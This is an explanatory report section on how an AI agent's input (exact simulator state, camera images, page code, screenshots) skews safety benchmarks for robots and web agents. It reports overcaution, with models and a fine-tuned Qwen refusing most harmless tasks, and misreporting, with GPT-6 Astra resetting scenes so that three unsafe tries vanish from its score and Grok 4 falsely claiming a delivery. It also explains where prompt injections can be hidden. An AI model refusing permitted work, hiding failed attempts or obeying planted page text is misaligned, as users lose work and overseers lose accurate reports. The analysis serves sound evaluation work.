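In the Embodied First Exam, agents attempted tasks either with full simulator access or through sensors. Its safety suite has 72 tasks and pairs hazardous requests with harmless ones of the same kind. The agent has to refuse the hazardous requests and carry out the harmless ones, even when the hazard is hidden or appears only during the task. Software checks what physically happens in the simulation, so a written refusal doesn't help if the robot has already done something hazardous, such as tipping a pan.

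Wang and colleagues report no scores with full access for this suite, so the results can't show whether agents would act more safely if they knew the exact state of the room. In separate runs with exact object positions, they sensibly left out hazard labels, since an entry such as "hazard: wet floor" would have told the agent about a hazard it was supposed to notice for itself.

The suite still shows that the best agent overall is not always the safest. GPT-6 Astra failed 13 of the 50 core tests that use sensors, and Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon solved each of those 13. No other suite had as many such cases. Each agent had only one attempt, so luck may explain some of them.

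In about an eighth of the failures that Wang and colleagues analysed in this suite, the robot had completed every stage of its task at some point. In most of those attempts, it had broken a rule. A test that scored only task completion would probably have counted many of them as successes.

Stating the safety rules in the instruction seems to help. ManiGuard, another suite in the exam, does this. Of the 22 suites with at least five sensor tests, it was the only one where the three strongest agents together succeeded in at least 60% of attempts. But it has only seven core tests, and its tasks differ from those of the safety suite.

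One ManiGuard task shows how full access can hide unsafe behaviour. The robot has to clean a box and then tip a tray so that a potato rolls in without the robot touching it. With full access, GPT-6 Astra touched or flung the potato in its first three tries, then reset the scene, changed the angle of the wrist and passed. When the agent worked through sensors, it failed because one finger touched the potato once, although the potato later reached the box. The software grades only the final recording, so the full-access score shows a clean success and leaves out the three discarded tries, which would matter most if the object were a beaker of acid.

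*From bits to atoms* makes the same criticism of simulated tests in general, pointing out that resetting an episode doesn't demonstrate physical recovery. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this problem in their experiment with extra resets by keeping violations on record when the agent returned to a saved scene.

### Planted instructions in page code and on the screen

Web agents face a different danger, because people other than the user write most of what these agents read. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in a product review, an email or an advertisement, hoping the agent will follow it as if it came from the user. Whether the instruction reaches the agent depends on the form of the agent's input.

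| Where the planted text is | Agent that reads page code | Agent that sees screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text on the page | Receives it | Receives it if it scrolls that far |
| Code that the browser doesn't display | Receives it, unless the harness removes it | Doesn't receive it |
| Words inside a picture | Usually receives only the picture's label, if there is one | Receives it if the words are legible |

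Suppose a test contains 100 attacks, half in undisplayed page code and half inside pictures, and an agent obeys 20% of the planted instructions that reach it. It obeys 10 if it reads only page code, a different 10 if it sees only screenshots, and all 20 if it gets both. The total doubles with both inputs because twice as many attacks reach the agent, even though it obeys the same share of them.

If the test's builders had put all 100 attacks in undisplayed code, the screenshot agent would have obeyed none and appeared immune. A test should therefore report how many attacks reached the agent as well as how many it obeyed. It should also use the same inputs as the finished product, because a company that later adds page code to a screenshot agent, perhaps to help it click more accurately, gives attackers another way in.

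The harness also affects the result. Software that shortens a page before the model reads it may accidentally delete a planted instruction, and software that shrinks a screenshot may make small print illegible. Both make the agent safer against those particular attacks without making the model better at recognising them. The protection may disappear when the developer adjusts the software or the model becomes able to read smaller print.

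Receiving both inputs could also help an agent defend itself, because it could compare them and find text that appears in the code but not on the screen. Such text is a reason for suspicion, although ordinary pages contain plenty of harmless hidden text.

The same differences affect warnings that a page's owner wants the agent to notice. An administration page might have a banner image that reads "Live system: changes are permanent". If the image has no text label, an agent that reads only the accessibility tree won't know about the warning. It may then delete a record it takes for test data and be scored as reckless. The same model might have stopped if it had seen the screen, in which case the test understates its safety.

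Testing an agent on page code can also make it look safer than it is. On the screen, a button may show only a small picture of a bin, while its name in the code is "delete-all-records". An agent that reads the code and declines to press the button has shown that it understands the name, but it might not recognise the danger from the picture alone.

### When failure looks like caution

An agent can avoid harm because it refuses a harmful request or because it can't carry it out. Suppose two agents each receive 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. Agent A refuses 20 of the harmful requests whatever input it gets, and agent B refuses 85. Both attempt all the harmless requests, and with exact state both complete 80% of what they attempt. With a camera, agent A completes only 15% of what it attempts.

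| | Agent A, exact state | Agent A, camera | Agent A, camera and better vision | Agent B, exact state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests attempted | 80 | 80 | 80 | 15 |
| Harmful requests completed | 64 | 12 | 40 | 12 |
| Harmless requests completed | 80 | 15 | 50 | 80 |

Agent A with a camera tried to do harm 80 times and agent B only 15, yet the two are equally safe if judged only by the harm they complete. If better vision raises A's completion rate to 50%, its harmful completions more than triple, although A is no more willing to do harm than before. The last row shows the difference, because an agent that also fails at most harmless tasks probably hasn't been holding back.

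Real gaps can be proportionally this large. On the exam's ordinary tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeds about two and a half times as often with full access as through sensors. Completion rates on equally difficult harmful tasks would differ by a similar proportion, even if the agent were equally willing to attempt them in both settings.

Some test designs reduce the problem. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) has 750 tasks with obvious and less obvious hazards in a simulated home. The agent writes a high-level plan and a separate controller carries it out, so clumsy movements are less likely to hide a dangerous plan. Wang and colleagues use harmless twin requests to detect an agent that does nothing or refuses everything. Their exam also has a general rule that a robot must fail every task if it does nothing.

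Cui and colleagues' single-image tasks show why harmless requests are necessary. The table gives percentages for six models.

| Model | Everything correct | Went ahead when caution was needed | Held back when it could safely go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1 | 4.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8 | 6.5 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8 | 1.2 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3 | 64.7 | 1.9 |
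| Qwen3.5-35B | 24.1 | 0.4 | 82.6 |
| RoboBrain 2.0 3B | 5.3 | 1.1 | 96.2 |

RoboBrain 2.0 3B, a small model made for robots, scored as safer than Claude in the middle column, probably because it held back by habit and not because it understood the scenes. It also held back on nearly every harmless task. When it received image sequences instead of single images, it went ahead in 44% of the cases that needed caution.

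The overall score can mislead too. Qwen3.5-4B got more tasks entirely right than the much larger Qwen3.5-35B, although it went ahead in almost two-thirds of the situations that called for caution. It benefited from scoring rules that don't require a model to identify any hazard when going ahead is the correct answer.

Training can also make a model too cautious while reducing its unsafe actions. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on a separate set of 40,000 safety examples. On the image sequences, the model had gone ahead in 23% of the cases that needed caution, and after training it stopped doing so. But it also held back on 72% of the harmless tasks, up from 47%, and handed control to a person in 56% of the cases where the robot could have fixed the problem itself, up from 7%.

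For robots, even counting completed harmful tasks understates the harm, because a failed attempt can also hurt someone. An agent that can't carry a pan of hot oil to the table may drop it on the way. The robot dog that caught its leg in a trash can and dragged the can along a corridor was attempting a harmless task. A safety test with a camera therefore needs to record what the robot knocked over, spilled or ran into, including in failed attempts.

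## What agents in use receive

Whether a test's input is fair depends on what the finished agent will receive. In 2026, most major browser agents receive screenshots and some of the page's structure, while desktop agents work mainly from screenshots. Robots receive nearly exact information only in places that people have prepared for them.

### Browser and desktop agents

Anthropic gives developers separate tools for desktops and web pages. The *Computer use tool* lets Claude control a whole desktop through screenshots and mouse positions. The *Browser use tool* adds the accessibility tree, so Claude can also click an element by its reference. Anthropic recommends reading the tree before taking a screenshot. Where the tree has no useful entry, which is common with embedded video and remote desktops, Claude uses screenshots and positions instead.

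Google offers developers a computer-use tool for Gemini that works from a screenshot and the page's address at every step. The search-marketing agency Dejan studied Chrome's open-source code and tested the browser's built-in Gemini assistant. It found that Chrome turns the page into a tree of elements, converts the tree to text and passes the text to Gemini with a reference for each element. A screenshot-only test of Gemini therefore resembles the computer-use tool much more than the assistant in Chrome.

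OpenAI also offers both a screenshot tool and a browser tool. The table also includes two finished agents: the extension described in Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* and the agent described in OpenClaw's *Browser agent tools*.

| Agent or tool | Images | Structured information |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's desktop tool | Screenshots | Cursor position |
| Anthropic's browser tool | Screenshots | Accessibility tree and page text |
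| Claude in Chrome | Screenshots | Page text and DOM state |
| OpenAI's screenshot tool | Screenshots | None |
| OpenAI's browser tool | Only if the developer's software returns them | Page text and a list of controls |
| Google's computer-use tool | Screenshots | Page address |
| OpenClaw | Screenshots | Tree of interface elements |

Desktop agents often receive more than the table shows. Anthropic's introductory example gives Claude a command line and a text editor, which Claude typically uses alongside the desktop tool and can use to bypass the screen. OpenAI recommends letting GPT-6 Astra write code that operates the browser or desktop and returns text or images. In the browser version, that code can use Playwright, so the model can read the page's DOM at any point, but measuring how often it does so would require a log of each run.

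Developers also select what an agent receives. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent has to fill in a visitor badge form. The developer's code sends it the page text and a manually written list of two controls, a text box labelled "Name" and a button labelled "Create badge". The agent can hardly choose the wrong control from such a list. A company that writes these lists for its own forms can fairly test its agent with them, but an agent for unfamiliar websites won't have them.

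Screenshots also vary in what they show the model. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) lists a maximum of 1,568 pixels on an image's longer edge for the Claude 4.6 models and 2,576 for Opus 4.7. Larger images are shrunk before the model sees them, and clicks become much less accurate. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K display is about 5 pixels wide after the image shrinks to 1280 by 720. Some dropdown menus never appear in a browser screenshot because the operating system draws them outside the captured page. A person can see these menus, but an agent has to operate them through the keyboard or the DOM.

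Products also differ from bare models in how they handle planted instructions. By default, Anthropic's page-reading command returns only visible elements, which should exclude text the browser doesn't display if the developer's software follows that default. Anthropic also runs classifiers over what the browser returns. By contrast, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that malicious instructions may be hidden from the user but visible to the agent. A prompt-injection test that gives a model raw HTML and no classifiers could therefore overstate the danger in one product but estimate it fairly well in another.

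Most of this information comes from the companies, and it describes what an agent can receive more often than what it used on a particular task. For example, Claude in Chrome's permissions show that it may take screenshots, but not when it does. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* says that the agent in the ChatGPT Atlas browser interprets pages using ARIA tags, the roles and labels that developers add for screen readers, but doesn't say whether the agent also received screenshots. Dejan's analysis is more independent, but the browser's code can't show what Google's servers do with the page afterwards.

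### Missing labels on real websites

An agent that relies on roles and labels needs websites to provide them. WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, automatically checks the home pages of a million popular websites every year. In 2026 it found an average of 56.1 errors per page, up from 51 in 2025. According to yearly figures collected by the web designer Matthias Ott, 95.9% of the home pages had at least one detectable failure, compared with 94.8% in 2025 and 97.8% in 2019. Six kinds of error make up 96% of the errors found.

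These percentages don't measure how many accessibility trees are faulty, because a page can fail WebAIM's check and still have a complete tree. Aaron Gustafson, in *The WebAIM Million*, lists poor contrast, missing labels, empty buttons and missing image descriptions among the most common errors every year. Missing labels leave gaps in the tree. Poor contrast doesn't affect the tree, though it may make a screenshot harder to read.

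Automatic checks also miss some errors that matter to agents. Software can detect that a button has no label, but usually not that a button labelled "Save" deletes the file. The survey covers home pages, but agents do much of their work in forms, shopping carts and accounts.

Labels are often missing on ordinary websites, so a test whose pages all have clean labels can overstate how well an agent will do there, even if it gives the agent the right kind of input. A test builder could address this by deleting some labels, ideally at the rate they are missing from the sites where the agent will work.

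### WebMCP

Websites may eventually offer functions that agents can call directly, as the WebMCP proposal describes. A shop might offer one that takes a product number and a quantity, so an agent could put two packs of batteries in the cart without finding a button on the screen or in the page code. Google (2026) explains that developers can declare what an element is for, so the agent doesn't have to guess.

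WebMCP is still an experiment. Brosset (2026) describes it as joint work by Microsoft and Google, whose browsers share an engine. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft, *WebMCP*, is not a web standard or on the standards track. Google opened a trial to developers in Chrome 149 in June. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* lists the trial as running until version 156, with general release estimated for version 157. Minutes from the W3C (2026), the web's main standards body, show that its architecture group had not finished reviewing the proposal by 20 August. The group's review page still marked "multi-stakeholder support" as missing.

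Existing web tests may not show what WebMCP could add. According to The Drop Times' *Google Details WebMCP Origin Trial for Chrome 149 With DevTools Support*, WebMCP needs an open tab and doesn't work in a headless browser (one without a visible window). Many automated tests use headless browsers. A site also has to offer functions before an agent can call them, so copies of websites made for older benchmarks would need new code.

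The shop's function also reduces several steps to one, much as the ready-made choices did for Jev in Pokémon. An agent's score with such functions would therefore be a poor predictor of how well it handles a shop without them.

### Robots in prepared places, homes and streets

Some robots have access to exact positions in actual use. In a factory cell, the robot arm is bolted to the floor and a clamp holds each part in the same place, so the control program can store the part's position. In some warehouses, robots read printed markers on the floor to find out where they are, and a database records which shelf holds each product. A test for such robots can fairly supply the same information.

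The database available to a picking robot may show that a toothbrush is in bin 14, but not which way it is lying or whether a box of soap is on top of it. A fair test would therefore give the robot the bin's position and leave it to find the toothbrush with its camera.

Nobody keeps a full, current record of what is in a family's kitchen or on a city street. Waymo's driverless taxis use cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and detailed maps made in advance. The maps show lanes and kerbs but not pedestrians. A test that supplied only camera images would leave out sensors the taxi has, while one that supplied a simulator's list of every road user would include some the taxi might not detect, such as a cyclist hidden behind a lorry.

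Some home robots work with far less input. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for humanoid robots, including turning a key in a lock, hanging up a shirt and spreading peanut butter. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, using cameras and no force sensors. Holson had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require a sense of touch. A camera on the robot's wrist apparently substituted for touch, because it showed the knife bending and the bread squashing.

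This is good evidence that a robot can do delicate household tasks without exact state or touch, but much weaker evidence that it can do them reliably. The company trained its robots on hundreds of demonstrations of each task, and a successful video doesn't show how many attempts failed. Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail. He also notes that Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

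### A robot asked to pass the butter

In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a physical robot with ordinary sensors. The researchers work at Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real settings. Their robot, a TurtleBot 4, is built on a wheeled base from iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. It has no arms, so people put things on its tray.

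The models received photographs from the robot's camera and a map with a grid drawn over it. The robot's software made the map with a laser scanner, tracked the robot's position and steered around obstacles. A model could tell the robot to drive a certain distance, turn, or go to a point on the map, and could exchange messages with people. Each model attempted each of six tasks five times. Three people did the same tasks through a web page with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the building beforehand. The table gives success rates as percentages.

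| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Identify the bag with butter in it | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Notice that the user has left their desk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 20 | 20 | 20 | 67 |
| Plan a route in stages of up to 4 metres | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Make the whole delivery | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
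| Average | 40 | 37 | 30 | 95 |

Three other models averaged between 7% and 27%. The order of the models means little with so few attempts, as Gemini led Claude by only one success in 30. The gap between models and people is far too large for the small number of attempts to explain, and it can't come from a difference in input, because both had the same photographs and map.

Better perception would have fixed only some of the failures. In the waiting task, Grok 4 reported that it had delivered the butter, then set off for its charger six seconds later. In the route task, models repeatedly picked points in a straight line through walls shown on the map. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60% score to luck, because failed attempts happened to push the robot round a corner.

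In the missing-user case, by contrast, the map marked where the user normally sat, and the model had to detect from the camera that nobody was there. Sharrock and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of social understanding, but the models may also have relied too heavily on the map. If a simulator had reported the user's current position, the test would not have revealed this weakness.

The models had similar trouble driving the robot near stairs. Early on, they tried to drive down them, but stopped after a line was added to the prompt explaining that the robot had wheels. Later, a model approached some stairs to photograph them so that it could warn people, and accidentally drove over the edge.

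Butter-Bench has no version with exact state, so it can't show how many points models would gain from better information. The models it tested all date from 2025. Newer models are much better at controlling robots and would probably score well above 40%.

### Testing one model for two products

If a company tests a model for a kitchen robot by giving it the exact positions of objects, the score will probably be too high, because the robot won't be given those positions in a real kitchen.

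Testing the ordering agent from screenshots alone could underestimate its performance if the product will also give it the accessibility tree. On ComponentBench's web tasks, the choice between these inputs made a large difference for GPT-5 mini and little for GPT-5.4, so the company would have to measure the difference for its own model.

Many products will use both kinds of input. Say the ordering agent completes 80% of its tasks on sites with functions it can call and 50% on sites where it must use the screen. If 30% of its orders go to sites with functions, it will complete 59% overall. A test with functions alone would overstate that by 21 points, and a screen-only test would understate it by 9. The calculation requires knowing how often the agent uses each kind of input, and usually only the company running the agent has the logs to work that out.
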